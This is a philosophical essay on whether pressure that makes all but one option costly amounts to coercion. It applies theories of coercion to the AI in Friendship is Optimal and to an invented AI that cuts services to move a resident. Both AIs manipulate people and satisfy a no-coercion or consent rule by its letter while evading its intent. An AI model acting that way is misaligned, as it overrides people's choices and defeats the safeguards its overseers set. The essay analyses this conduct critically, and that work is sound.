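# When a Benevolent AI Makes Every Option but One Costly: Pressure, Coercion and Duress

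## The question and a worked case

Coercion means getting someone to act by a threat or by force. Lawyers, doctors and philosophers all rely on the idea, but they disagree about what else it requires and where its limits are. One disagreement is about pressure, which means making a person's options better or worse in order to influence their choice. A manager puts pressure on a worker he wants to resign when he gives her the worst shifts. A city puts pressure on drivers when it charges them to enter its centre. Many people would call the manager coercive and fewer would say that of the city, although both make one option worse so that people will choose another.

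The same question arises for a benevolent AI, meaning one that aims at the good of the person it affects, whether or not it judges that good correctly. Such an AI could strictly follow a rule against forcing or threatening anyone and still make every option but one so costly that people choose the one it favours.

*Friendship is Optimal*, a fan fiction story published online in late 2012 by a writer using the pen name Iceman, is about an AI of this sort. A game studio builds Celest-A.I. to run an online game based on the cartoon series My Little Pony, and gives it a single drive, to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. According to the fan wiki page TV Tropes' *Friendship is Optimal*, the AI finds a way to move human minds into the game permanently, though people lose their bodies, and it sets out to upload everyone. It may upload people only with their consent, and its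 programming forbids it to coerce them directly, so it arranges their circumstances until they agree. Life outside the game also gets worse as more people upload, because some of them leave essential but dull jobs. One character, Lars, went along with the uploading business for the money, which then loses its value.

Lars objects that all this amounts to coercion. The AI replies that it does not, under the definition in its programming. In the story's wording, it isn't coercion to put people in a situation where, "by their own choices, they increase the likelihood that they'll upload". The rule does limit the AI somewhat. The last man on Earth keeps refusing, and he dies outside the game.

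Iceman no longer believes the forecast behind the story, and argued in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) against the whole scenario of an AI that improves itself into a superintelligence. The puzzle about consent would arise even with an AI that just ran the buses and the clinics.

### The relocation case

The following case is invented. An AI runs the public services of a region, and Rosa lives there on a flood plain. The AI wants her to leave for her own safety. She can stay, or move to her sister's village, the nearby town or the city. She values staying at 10, the village at 8, the town at 7 and the city at 6. The AI thinks she gives too little weight to the floods. After counting the flood risk, it values staying, the village and the town at 2 each, and it agrees with her 6 for the city.

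The AI then takes seven steps. Each makes one option worth 2 points less to Rosa, and none affects the city.

| Step | What the AI does | Stay | Village | Town | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 10 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 1 | Closes the local clinic | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | Raises the price of flood insurance | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | Ends the bus to the village | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | Rations rural power | 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
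| 5 | Stops farm loans in the village | 4 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | Raises rents in the town | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | Closes the town's job office | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

After the seventh step, the AI asks Rosa whether she will move to the city, and she agrees. Her reasoning is sound, since moving scores 6 and her other options score 4, 4 and 3. The AI has told her nothing false, named no penalty for staying and used no physical force.

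Rosa's favourite option changes three times. The village overtakes her home at step 2, the town overtakes the village at step 3, and the city becomes her favourite only at step 6, although it has not improved. She ends 4 points below where she began by her own figures, but 4 points above by the AI's, because the AI rated her home at 2 from the start. If the AI is right about the floods, it may well have saved her life.

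The numbers are crude. In a real region, closing a clinic would probably hurt the village too, and losses wouldn't come in equal amounts. But using fixed amounts lets us say exactly what changed, when, and for whom. The case is also simpler than the story in that the AI makes every cut itself, in order to move Rosa. In the story, Celest-A.I.'s targets lose some of what they had because other people have left.

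### Persuasion, nudges, manipulation and force

The AI could instead have tried to persuade Rosa to move to the city by showing her the flood records for her street and letting her dispute them. Persuasion gives a person reasons that she can check, weigh and reject. If Rosa then concluded that her home was worth only 4 to her, staying would have the same value as in the last row of the table. But the value would have fallen because she had changed her estimate of the house, and if the records are accurate, her new estimate would be closer to the truth. The seven steps make the house a worse place to live without changing her estimate of it.

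John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a man's own good justifies arguing and pleading with him, but not compelling him or "visiting him with any evil in case he do otherwise" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*). Closing Rosa's clinic looks much like visiting her with an evil, though the fit is imperfect because the AI closes it before she has refused anything.

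Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised a gentler method in their book *Nudge* (2008). They define a nudge as an aspect of the setting in which people choose that predictably changes their behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. They add that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid. For example, the AI might send Rosa a relocation form with the box for the city already ticked.

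The condition about incentives is the most important part of that definition. A ticked box moves people who don't much mind where they go or who aren't paying attention. Rosa does mind, with her home at 10 and the city at 6, so she crosses out the tick and loses half a minute. Because a strong preference protects people in this way, Thaler and Sunstein can defend nudging as a mild paternalism (interference with a person's choice for that person's own good) that still leaves people free to go their own way. Closing a clinic affects attentive and stubborn people too, because it lowers what they get if they hold out, and a long enough series of cuts will move almost anybody. Without the condition, every tax and fine would count as a nudge, and the term would no longer be limited to mild interventions.

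The AI in the relocation case forbids nothing, and all four options are still open after step 7, so it meets half of the definition of a nudge. It fails the other half because a single step removes a fifth of the value Rosa's home had for her at the start. The definition also requires a nudge to be easy and cheap to avoid, and Rosa has no easy or cheap way to avoid the effects of the missing clinic. The step therefore isn't a nudge, even if an AI reading the definition literally could object that a clinic is not an *economic* incentive.

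Manipulation leaves a person's options unchanged and interferes with their judgement. Philosophers haven't settled on a definition, but the standard examples involve exploiting a weakness instead of offering a reason. The AI might notice that Rosa frightens most easily late at night and send her flood footage then. The footage could all be genuine. Celest-A.I. does this constantly. According to TV Tropes, it exploits one character's failures at dating, and it gets Lars drunk before talking to him about uploading, possibly by putting alcohol straight into his bloodstream. Its consent rule doesn't require people to understand what they are agreeing to, so it can accept the required words from Lars while he is drunk.

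The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes emotional manipulation, mere disapproval and wheedling from coercion by explicit stipulation. This settles how the word is used, but not whether manipulating Rosa would be any better than coercing her. A person could reasonably think manipulation worse, since Rosa may never find out that it happened. The AI could combine the two, for instance by lying about why the clinic closed. Pressure alone, though, depends on Rosa thinking clearly, because only someone who compares the options properly will respond to the cuts.

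An AI can also apply pressure by making an option better. It could have added a good flat and a job to the city option until Rosa valued it at 11, and she would have left a home she still valued at 10. That counts as pressure in the neutral sense, and most people would not object to it, though philosophers dispute whether an offer can ever coerce.

The AI could use physical force, which needs no decision from Rosa, by locking her in a driverless bus and taking her to the city. In 1966 the philosopher J. R. Lucas defined force by what happens to a man however recalcitrant he is, and said that a man suffers coercion when someone uses force against him or when the threat of force determines his behaviour. This bus ride is force by his definition, because Rosa arrives in the city whatever she does. In the relocation case she can refuse and go on living in a house worth 4.

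Lucas's exact wording is broader than his test suggests. It counts as force anything that happens in a man's environment against his wishes and despite all his efforts to stop it. That would include the clinic's closing, which Rosa can't stop, but also a neighbour's ugly fence. The narrower reading is better, and it fits Lucas's model case, which was imprisonment. So the AI used no force on Rosa. If it coerced her, it did so by a threat. But Robert Nozick's influential 1969 definition requires a communicated claim, such as "leave by June or I cut your power", and the AI never said anything like that.

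### What hangs on the word

It matters whether something counts as coercion because people draw further conclusions from calling it that. Michael Garnett's *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* collects three of these conclusions from earlier philosophers. If A coerces B into doing something, then A acts wrongly. It is also wrong to hold B fully responsible for what B did, and wrong to hold B to any consent or promise B gave under coercion. Each conclusion carries the qualifier "at least prima facie", meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. Garnett thinks those considerations would have to be quite strong. Enforcing a contract that someone signed under coercion, for example, would take a substantial justification.

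Suppose that by moving, Rosa breaks a promise to look after an elderly neighbour, and that her agreement with the AI also transfers ownership of her house. If the AI coerced her, it needs a strong justification for what it did, the neighbour should blame Rosa less, and she has a strong case for getting the house back. If it didn't, she made a hard choice and must accept the consequences, and any complaint she has against the AI must have some other basis.

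Some philosophers have rejected part of the list. Thomas Hobbes held that "covenants extorted by fear are valid", which denies the conclusion about consent. Thomas Aquinas thought that a man dragged along by others acts involuntarily and escapes blame, but that a man who gives in to fear of violence still acts voluntarily. Both views appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's history of the subject. On either view, Rosa would have trouble getting out of her agreement even if the AI *had* threatened her.

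Garnett uses a pair of cases to show how much the conclusions depend on background rights. In both, a man urgently needs medicine and a pharmacist will hand it over only for $50. One pharmacist runs a private business and charges a fair price. The other draws a public salary, has a duty to dispense the medicine free of charge, and wants the $50 as a kickback. Both customers have little choice but to pay, but only the corrupt pharmacist's customer has a claim to his money back on the ground that the payment was coerced, because he already had a right to the medicine.

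Garnett calls theories that accept this lesson *moralised*. Roughly, they hold that A coerces B only by proposing to violate someone's rights. He thinks such a theory is broadly correct for conclusions about wrongdoing, blame and consent. In Rosa's case, much would then depend on administrative facts, such as whether residents of the flood plain had a right to a clinic or whether the AI was free to put it wherever it chose.

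Garnett considers cases that are awkward for the moralised view. A woman tells a man who is desperately in love with her that she will leave him unless he cuts his ties with his religious community. She has every right to leave, yet many people feel that she coerces him. A government that threatens drunk drivers with a fair penalty violates nobody's rights, yet many people call that coercion too. Garnett answers that people can use the word both to mark certain acts as wrong and to describe something bad in a person's life, namely subjection to someone else's will. An AI acting within its rights could still do Rosa this second kind of harm.

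The drunk-driving law also shows why it helps to separate three questions: whether something is coercion, whether it is wrong, and whether it is justified. Someone may call the law coercive, grant that there is always some reason not to threaten people, and still support the law without hesitation because it saves lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few writers think coercion is never justified, since no society seems able to do without it. The late-night footage, by contrast, is not coercion on the usual definitions, but that doesn't seem to make it acceptable.

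A benevolent AI could go wrong by treating the answer to one question as the answer to another. Celest-A.I. reasons from "this is not coercion" to "I may do this". An AI in charge of flood safety might reason from "this saves her life" to "this is not coercion". That doesn't follow either, just as an operation that saves an unwilling patient's life is still done against his will.

On a moralised theory, an AI also can't start by asking whether a plan is coercive and drop the plan if it is, though that would be the convenient order. If coercion consists in proposing to violate rights, the AI has to know what Rosa's rights are before it can tell whether closing her clinic coerces her, and a rule that only forbids coercion doesn't specify those rights. Garnett raises the general worry that moralised theories stop coercion from being a basic moral concept. The practical worry for someone writing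 rules for an AI is that the protection offered by a ban on coercion, or a requirement of consent, depends on how those terms are defined.

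## Threats, offers and the baseline

### Nozick's conditions

Most of the modern debate about coercion starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay. Nozick defined coercion by a list of conditions, all of which must hold for one agent, P, to coerce another, Q, into not doing some action A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies the list to six. In the relocation case P is the AI, Q is Rosa, and A is living anywhere but the city.

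| Nozick's condition | Rosa's case |
|---|---|
| P aims to keep Q from choosing A | Holds. The AI wants her in the city. |
| P communicates a claim to Q | Fails. The AI asks whether she will move, but makes no claim about what it will do. |
| The claim indicates that if Q does A, P will bring about something that makes A less desirable to Q than not doing A | Fails. Staying has become less desirable than moving, but the AI never said that it would make it so. |
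| Q finds the claim credible | Fails. Rosa has no claim to believe or doubt. |
| Q does not do A | Holds. She moves. |
| Part of Q's reason is to make it less likely that P will bring about the consequence | Fails. The clinic has already closed, and moving won't reopen it. |

Most of these failures come from the missing claim, but her reasons are a separate matter, because she moves to get away from cuts the AI has already made. Suppose, though, that she has noticed that something closes every few months, and moves partly because the AI would have no reason to continue once she had left. Then she is acting to prevent a consequence, as Nozick requires, and she might learn as much from such a regular pattern as from a letter. It still wouldn't be a threat on his account unless the AI meant her to read it that way.

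Nozick had good reasons for being this strict. A 2026 handout for a university ethics course, also titled *Coercion*, goes through the cases that led him to refine an earlier definition by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. In one, a man shouts "One more step, and you are dead!", meaning that he will shoot. The walker, who has seen a loose rock overhead, takes the shout for a friendly warning and stops out of caution. Nozick therefore adds that Q must know P has threatened him. Another case is the remark "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off." This may well silence the other person, but he would be no worse off for having spoken, so Nozick doesn't count it as coercion.

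Announcing the cuts would not automatically have made them threats either. According to the same handout, Nozick separates threats from warnings by P's motive. An employer warns his workers if he would really rather close his factory than deal with a union and says so only to inform them. He threatens them if he would rather stay open but commits himself to closing in order to deter them from voting for the union. By that test, an AI that closed Rosa's clinic because the building was unsafe, and told her in advance, would have warned her. The AI in the relocation case closes the clinic *because* that makes her home worse, so if it had given her the same notice, it would have been threatening her.

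The AI gave her no notice, so by Nozick's definition it did not coerce her. Does that clear the AI, or does the definition have a gap?

There is a case for clearing the AI of coercion. If coercion didn't require a communicated claim, a shopkeeper who stopped stocking cigarettes in the hope that his customers would quit might be coercing them. And denying that the AI coerced Rosa doesn't imply that she is free. Nozick held that a person can be unfree to do something without being coerced. His example is a man who would certainly be caught and punished if he robbed a bank, but has no idea of this. The AI's defender can likewise say that Rosa is unfree to live as she did before, though nobody has coerced her.

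But suppose one AI tells Rosa that it will make all seven cuts unless she moves. She believes it and leaves at once, so it never makes them, and her neighbours keep their clinic. A second AI makes the cuts without warning her. Both get her to the city, where she is at 6. Only the first satisfies Nozick's conditions, although the second did everything the first only threatened to do. Rosa could also have argued with the first AI, or appealed to somebody, before she lost anything. A rule against coercion in Nozick's sense would give an AI a reason to do the harm without threatening it first, which looks like a gap in the definition.

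Counting force as well as threats, as Lucas did, would fill part of the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* suggest that force might include destroying a person's property to constrain what the owner can do. That would cover an AI that wrecked Rosa's well, but it doesn't obviously cover one that closed a clinic she never owned.

Suppose that after the seventh step, before Rosa has agreed to anything, the AI also tells her that it will pay her a relocation grant if she moves to the city, and that the grant would raise the city from 6 to 7 for her. The AI has now communicated a conditional claim, so we can test it against Nozick's conditions. It sounds like an offer, but whether it is one depends on what we compare it with.

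### The same words from a robber and a drug company

A conditional threat and an ordinary offer both have the form "P will bring about C if and only if Q does A". *Coercion* gives the example of "Your money or your life", which could come from a robber or from a company that sells a life-saving drug. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, the philosopher Scott Anderson imagines selling his first edition of Mill's *On Liberty* to someone who desperately wants it. He demands a steep price and, in a sense, threatens to keep the book if the buyer won't pay. Most people would deny that this is coercion, because a buyer who walks away is no worse off than before they met.

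To tell a threat from an offer, we need a baseline, the situation against which a proposal makes someone better or worse off. The Stanford entry splits the proposal into its two halves, takes the half that the recipient likes less, and compares it with the baseline. For a robber's victim, that half is "if you keep your valuables, I will harm you". This is worse than the baseline, because people normally keep their valuables and nobody harms them, so the proposal is a threat. For a travel salesman's customer, it is "if you don't pay, you get no holiday". The salesman is making an offer, because people who haven't paid for a holiday normally don't get one.

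The proposal to Rosa has two halves, "if you move to the city, I will pay you" and "if you don't, I won't". She likes the second half less, but people who stay where they are don't normally get relocation grants. On its own, then, the grant looks just like the holiday.

The offer looks different when considered together with the seven cuts. Philosophers use the word "throffer" for a proposal that makes someone better off than the baseline if they comply and worse off if they don't. If the AI had announced its whole plan at the start, Rosa would have faced a throffer, with the city going up from 6 to 7 if she moved and her home going down from 10 to 4 if she stayed. The Stanford entry's procedure classes throffers as threats because the half that the recipient likes less puts her below the baseline. The AI can therefore make what would have been a threat look like an offer by carrying out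 the unpleasant half first and proposing only the pleasant half.

### The slave case

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". But "expected" can mean what will probably happen or what ought to happen. A parent who expects her son home by ten may be predicting when he will arrive or setting a rule.

Nozick gave a case in which the two meanings lead to opposite verdicts. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to anything the slave does. One day he says he will skip the next morning's beating if and only if the slave performs a task that is disagreeable, but less so than a beating. On the *predicted* baseline, which is what would probably have happened without the proposal, the slave would be beaten anyway. Refusing leaves him no worse off than usual and complying leaves him better off, so the owner has made him an offer.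 The *moral* baseline is what morality requires, which is that nobody beats or owns him. Refusing leaves him far below that, so the owner has threatened him.

Almost everyone thinks the owner coerces the slave if the slave gives in. But Nozick does not use the moral baseline in every case. In another of his examples, a drug dealer who normally sells an addict his dose for $20 says one day that he will sell it only if the addict also beats somebody up. This proposal is a threat on the predicted baseline, where the addict gets his dose for $20, but an offer on the moral baseline, where the dealer supplies no drugs at all. Nozick uses the predicted baseline here and calls the proposal a threat.

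His rule is to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two differ. The slave prefers the one in which nobody beats him, and the addict prefers his usual $20 deal to no drugs.

The rule gives plausible answers in both cases, but it is odd that Q's preferences should matter only when the baselines disagree. Michael Gorr asked why they should count for less when the baselines coincide, and proposed that they always settle the matter. The Stanford entry points out that an employer who says he fires shirkers would then be coercing them, because they would like to keep drawing their wages, and a power company that says it cuts off people who don't pay would be coercing them too, because they would like to keep the lights on. By the same reasoning, the AI would have been coercing Rosa long before the first cut, just by charging her for insurance that she would rather have had free.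 Nozick's own rule avoids this because it lets her choose only between two baselines that other facts have already fixed.

The slave owner's past beatings make his proposal look generous, and the AI's earlier cuts do the same for its grant when the grant is judged against the predicted baseline. By the time the AI offers the grant, Rosa expects to live without a clinic and with rationed power because of those cuts. But the slave can prevent the beating by complying, whereas the clinic will stay closed whatever Rosa says. She can only move somewhere the closure no longer affects her.

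### Frankfurt and Wertheimer

Harry Frankfurt thought that Nozick's appeal to the normal course of events goes wrong even in ordinary trade. When a merchant raises his prices, his customers are worse off than they normally are, yet he has only made them a poorer offer. The *Coercion* handout on Frankfurt sets out his alternative, a *subtraction* baseline, in which we remove the proposer's intervention and ask what would have happened. If the merchant had never dealt with his customers, they would have had none of his goods, so even his higher price adds an option. If a robber had never turned up, the passer-by would have kept both her money and her life.

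This works well for merchants and robbers, because removing them changes little else. When the proposer runs a region's public services, it is much harder to know what to remove. If we remove only the grant, Rosa is back to the day before, with a city worth 6. If we also remove the seven cuts, she is back to a home worth 10. If we remove the AI itself, there may be no bus, power or clinic, unless somebody else would have run them. On that reading, the AI could claim that everything it has ever provided was a favour, and that stopping is never a threat.

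Frankfurt recognized that refusing to help can amount to a threat. According to the handout, this happens when P has Q in his power. Q must have no ready way to get the help elsewhere, must need it to avoid a serious loss of welfare, and must face an unfair or improper price for it. Frankfurt's example of someone who lacks such power is a man who says "your money or your life" to a person whose magic boots can instantly carry her out of reach. Rosa has no such escape, because she depends on the AI for her clinic and her electricity, and she needs both. The remaining question is whether giving up her home is an unfair price for a life with decent services. The subtraction baseline can't answer that, because it is a moral question.

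Some philosophers have objected to putting the moral question there. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, borrows a counterexample from Daniel Lyons about a donor who has supported a college for years and threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor has no duty to give and is asking for something just, so he takes no improper advantage of anybody, but his threat still looks coercive. The second half of Frankfurt's essay, where he ties coercion to desires that a person can't resist, has also been more influential than his conditions about power.

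Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion* proposes a two-part test with a moral baseline. P's proposal to Q must be a threat, meaning that P will make Q worse off than Q ought to be if Q refuses, and it must leave Q no reasonable choice except to give in. To judge the first part, Wertheimer thinks it often helps to ask whether P proposes to violate Q's rights. He built the theory from American and other common-law cases on matters such as contracts, blackmail, plea bargains and consent to medical procedures. According to notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that different questions call for different baselines, but holds that we can tell when coercion is wrongful or changes the victim's responsibility only by using a moralised one.

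Maximilian Kiener's entry *Coercion*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two examples that show why people find this view attractive. An employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" coerces his employee, but one who says "do your job or I will fire you" doesn't. The penalty is the same in both cases, and the employee may dread it equally, but the employer has a right to impose it on those terms only in the second.

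Wertheimer's question is easier to answer when P proposes to do something to Q than when P proposes to stop helping. Throwing a passenger overboard violates his rights, but it is less clear whether refusing a drowning stranger an easy and safe rescue violates his. If it doesn't, a passing boatman could demand everything the stranger owns in return for rescuing him without making a threat. The Stanford notes raise this difficulty without settling it. The same difficulty applies to Rosa's case, because most of what the AI takes from her is something it stops providing.

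Her possible claims therefore need separate treatment. The strongest is probably to the clinic, particularly if the region promises every resident a doctor within a reasonable distance. If the law lets the AI put clinics wherever they treat the most patients, she may have no claim to this one. Her claim to the bus is weaker, because a public service doesn't have to run a nearly empty route forever, though Rosa might fairly expect some notice. Her claim to cheap insurance is the hardest to judge. If the AI is right about the floods, the old price may have been subsidized, and the new one may be closer to the cost of insuring her house. Rosa would then have had a claim to a price that matches the risk, and the AI might have given her that price, though in order to get her to leave.

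### The employer on the island

Zimmerman rejects moral baselines altogether. He asks whether capitalist employers coerce workers whose only alternative to a bad job is starving, which socialists and defenders of the market had long treated as a question about freedom. If coercion just means violating rights, he says, the two sides must first settle whether capitalism is just, and after that nobody will care whether it is also coercive. He thinks this definition gets the explanation backwards. In his view, coercion is wrong because it makes people unfree, and it makes them unfree by frustrating a strong desire not to face the choice in the first place. A robber's victim wants to hand over her wallet once she sees the gun, but she doesn't want to have to choose between her wallet and her life.

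In Zimmerman's best-known example, a destitute person lives on an island, and an employer offers her work at a wage that will barely keep her alive. The employer has also been stopping people from building boats. Without him, she could have reached the mainland and found something better. The work improves on her situation the day before, so by that baseline it seems to be an offer. Zimmerman's baseline is instead the situation she would be in if the employer had not specially interfered. The wage leaves her worse off than that, so he calls it a coercive offer.

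Scott Anderson's encyclopedia entry on the debate shares the title *Coercive Wage Offers* with Zimmerman's article and quotes the article's two conditions for an employer's wage offer to be coercive. The conditions, neither of which involves rights, are that workers would strongly prefer another situation that is technologically and economically feasible, and that employers prevent them from having it.

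Lawrence Alexander objected that this makes nearly every job offer coercive. A factory owner could give all his capital to his workers, who would much prefer that, and he "prevents" it by keeping what he owns. The same objection applies to an AI. It could always have given Rosa something better, such as a sea wall, and if failing to do so counts as prevention, nothing it proposes can be a mere offer.

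The objection is a good one against the general theory, but it has less force against Rosa's complaint. She had a home worth 10 until the AI began taking things away in order to move her, and she is comparing her position with that home, not with some better arrangement the AI might have set up for her. The employer on the island is in a similar position to the AI, since the islanders could have left if he had done nothing.

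Another reply to Zimmerman, in the Stanford entry's version, accepts his description of the island but holds that any coercion lies in stopping the boats, and that the later wage offer merely takes advantage of it. The entry suggests that the dispute may be more about words than substance, because both sides agree that the employer coerces the islanders at some point.

In Rosa's case, I would not call it only verbal if the reply were the last word, because everyone would probably consider stopping the boats coercion.

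An employer who burns boats or posts guards on the beach is using force. The AI closed a clinic and ended a bus route without using force in the narrow sense or making a threat in Nozick's sense. If the grant can't be coercive because it is only an offer, and the cuts can't be coercive because they were neither threats nor force, then the AI coerced nobody at any stage. Anyone who uses this reply therefore still has to explain what was wrong with the cuts.

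Someone can make an unattractive offer without having blocked the other person's alternatives. Suppose a landlord in the city hears that people are leaving the flood plain in a hurry and charges Rosa double. He didn't close her clinic, and she is better off for having his flat on the market. Zimmerman would say that he may be exploiting her without coercing her, where exploiting means using a much stronger bargaining position to keep most or all of the gain from a deal. But Kiener reports an example from Joel Feinberg in which a millionaire will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the child's mother sleeps with him. Feinberg calls this offer coercive even though the millionaire didn't cause her situation. Other philosophers drop the baseline and look directly at the stronger party's power.

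The charge of exploitation doesn't fit a benevolent AI very well. The landlord wants Rosa's money, while the AI gains nothing from her move and pays for it. If the AI has wronged her, the wrong is more like the employer's interference with the boats than his low wages.

### The grant against each baseline

Before the grant, Rosa's options were worth 4 for her home, 4 for the village, 3 for the town and 6 for the city. The grant raises the city to 7. For each baseline, the table compares moving, at 7, with her best option under that baseline, and staying, at 4, with what staying would have been worth. Each service that the baseline includes adds back the 2 points lost with it.

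| Baseline | Home | Best option | Moving with the grant | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The day before the grant | 4 | 6 | 1 better | No change |
| Rosa has a claim to the bus only | 4 | 6 | 1 better | No change |
| Rosa has a claim to the clinic only | 6 | 6 | 1 better | 2 worse |
| Rosa has a claim to the clinic and cheap insurance | 8 | 8 | 1 worse | 4 worse |
| Before any of the cuts | 10 | 10 | 3 worse | 6 worse |

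Measured against the predicted baseline, the grant leaves Rosa 1 point better off, so it is an offer. This assumes that the day before counts as normal, but it requires no view about her rights. Rosa might well answer that normal means the region as she knew it for most of her life. Measured against that baseline, the same grant leaves her 3 points worse off.

Nozick would use whichever baseline she prefers, the predicted or the moral one. If she had a claim to the clinic, she would prefer the baseline in which it remained open, and staying would leave her 2 points below that baseline. If she had no claim to anything the AI cut, the moral baseline would be no better for her than the predicted one, and the grant would be an offer.

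Wertheimer's answer also depends on exactly what Rosa has a claim to, as the table shows. A claim to the bus protects only the village, which would be worth 6 instead of 4, so it does nothing for Rosa if she stays at home. A claim to the clinic makes staying 2 points worse than it ought to be, even though moving with the grant still beats her best option by 1. Moving itself doesn't leave her worse off than she ought to be until cheap insurance is added to her claims.

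Frankfurt's baseline gives a gain of 1 if the intervention is the grant alone and a loss of 3 if it includes the cuts. To include the cuts, he would have to count ending a service as an intervention in itself, not just as the end of an earlier one. He could do that without saying that Rosa has a claim to the bus. Whether she has a claim would matter if he relied instead on his conditions about power, because he would then have to say whether the price was unfair.

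Zimmerman would use the situation before the cuts as the baseline and call the grant a coercive offer. His account doesn't require Rosa to have had a claim to the clinic, the bus or cheap insurance, but it does require them to have been feasible. If no doctor was willing to work on the flood plain any longer, the AI did not keep Rosa from having a clinic there. He also sets a threshold: doing what the proposer wants must be better for the person than refusing by some amount *n*, which he admits he can't fix precisely. He isn't sure whether demanding $199 from someone by threatening to throw ink on his $200 blazer would be coercion. For Rosa, moving was better than staying by 2 before the grant and is better by 3 afterwards. So the grant makes her better off than she was the day before, but it also brings the AI closer to Zimmerman's threshold.

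Rosa loses only the grant if she refuses, since the clinic stays closed either way, and this complicates Wertheimer's and Nozick's verdicts. Someone could argue that the AI's proposal concerns only the money, and so is an offer unless she already has a claim to that money. She might have a claim, because the AI may owe her compensation if it wrongly closed her clinic. An AI that pays compensation only to people who move is behaving like Garnett's corrupt pharmacist, who charges for medicine that his customer has a right to get free.

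All these figures are Rosa's own. By the AI's figures, her best option before the first cut was already the city at 6, so moving with the grant is 1 better however early the baseline is set. Nozick and Zimmerman would not let the AI use its own figures, because Nozick asks what is less desirable to Q and Zimmerman asks what Q strongly wants. Wertheimer wouldn't either, because if Rosa had a right to the clinic, the AI's opinion that she was better off without it doesn't take that right away.

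## When no acceptable alternative is left

After the seventh step, Rosa could still refuse the AI and stay in her house. If she later told her sister she'd had no choice, her sister would know what she meant, even though that was literally false.

People mean several things when they say that someone had no choice. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a course handout on Wertheimer's book, distinguishes some of these meanings. A mugging victim who says he had no choice but to hand over his wallet is defending his decision as the only sensible one. Someone who says that poor people have no choice but to join the army is pointing out how few careers are open to them. Wertheimer concluded that different facts can make such claims true, because people use them to support different conclusions. For example, pressure that invalidates a confession may not be enough to relieve someone of responsibility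 for a crime.

So Rosa might have had no choice in a sense that entitles her to her house back, but not in a sense that excuses her for leaving the elderly neighbour she had promised to look after.

### Frankfurt and Feinberg on pressure

Harry Frankfurt thought that whether a victim has a choice depends on the victim's psychology. According to the handout on his essay, *Coercion*, he held that a man who gives up his wallet because a beating would be worse has still made a decision and remains responsible for it. Frankfurt called this "duress", which is not the legal meaning of the word. He kept "coercion" for cases in which a desire beyond the victim's control determines what he does. His example is a man with a pathological terror of bees, who will get stung unless he performs some action. The man may believe that it would be more reasonable to put up with the sting, but he performs the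 action anyway because he can't control his fear.

Frankfurt also requires that the victim would prefer not to act on the desire. Suppose a man wants fame, wishes he didn't care about it, and can't refuse an offer to make him famous. Frankfurt says the offer coerces him, but would not coerce someone who wanted fame just as badly and was happy to want it.

By Frankfurt's test, the AI did not coerce Rosa. She compared an option worth 6 with others worth 4, 4 and 3 and chose the 6, and fear did not override her judgement. Under this test, an AI could close people's clinics without ever coercing them, as long as it kept them calm.

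Frankfurt was so strict because he thought that coercion removes moral responsibility and that only an overpowering desire could do that. But a robber's victim should get her wallet back even if she handed it over calmly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes that few others have made an overpowered will a necessary condition for coercion.

Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), accepted that pressure can make a choice unfree without being irresistible. He pictured the coercer as taking control of the victim's "option-switches" and closing the option she most wants, which is to refuse without suffering for it. He discussed how to compare the pressure from different demands and threats, and how to calculate the "total coercive burden" they place on her. The key measure is how frightening and unwelcome she herself finds the threat.

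The switches fit Rosa's situation well, except that there is no threat. She used to be able to both live at home and have a doctor nearby, and the AI removed that combination. The burden is harder to calculate. If we count only how strongly the figures favour the city, it is 2 points, the gap between moving and her next best option. But the AI could have produced a gap of 6 without taking anything away, by leaving her home at 10 and spending enough on the city option to raise it to 16.

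According to *Coercion and coercive offers*, Feinberg called the millionaire's offer to the mother of the sick child a "freedom-enhancing coercive offer", because it forces her to choose between two evils but also gives her a way to save the child that she didn't have before. But if only the pressure matters, an extremely tempting offer is as coercive as a threat, which is one of the two problems that the Stanford entry finds in Feinberg's account. People have done terrible things for fame, wealth and love, and hardly anybody would excuse them because the reward was large.

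We could try to fix the measure by adding what Rosa loses even if she complies. The cuts lower the value of her best option from 10 to 6, so she loses 4 points, whereas she loses nothing under the generous offer. That result is sensible, but it relies on comparing her present position with an earlier one, and Feinberg's measure was supposed to work without a baseline.

The other problem concerns unusual fears. On Feinberg's account, someone with a dire fear of a pat on the back is coerced if a stranger threatens to pat him, however trivial the threat seems to everyone else. This looks absurd when the stranger is joking and doesn't know about the fear, but much less so when an AI chose the threat because it had read about the fear in the man's medical records. An AI that runs the clinics will often know such things, so the objection is weaker here than in a dispute between strangers.

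### A reasonable choice to give in

The second part of Wertheimer's test is whether the proposal leaves the victim any reasonable choice except to give in. This is a judgement about what we can expect of a person, so the strength of her feelings doesn't settle it. The answer also depends on what the other party demands. A threatened beating may leave someone no reasonable choice except to sign a contract, but we would probably not say the same if the demand was to commit a murder. *How to Do Away with Coercion in the Law* (Wright, 2022) gives a more extreme example, in which someone kills innocent people because a man has threatened to break her phone.

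Moving house is less serious than killing someone, so a milder threat can leave Rosa with no acceptable alternative. If she refused to move, she would stay on a flood plain with no local clinic, more expensive insurance and rationed power. A court or a friend could well decide that nobody should have to put up with that, in which case she would meet the second part of Wertheimer's test.

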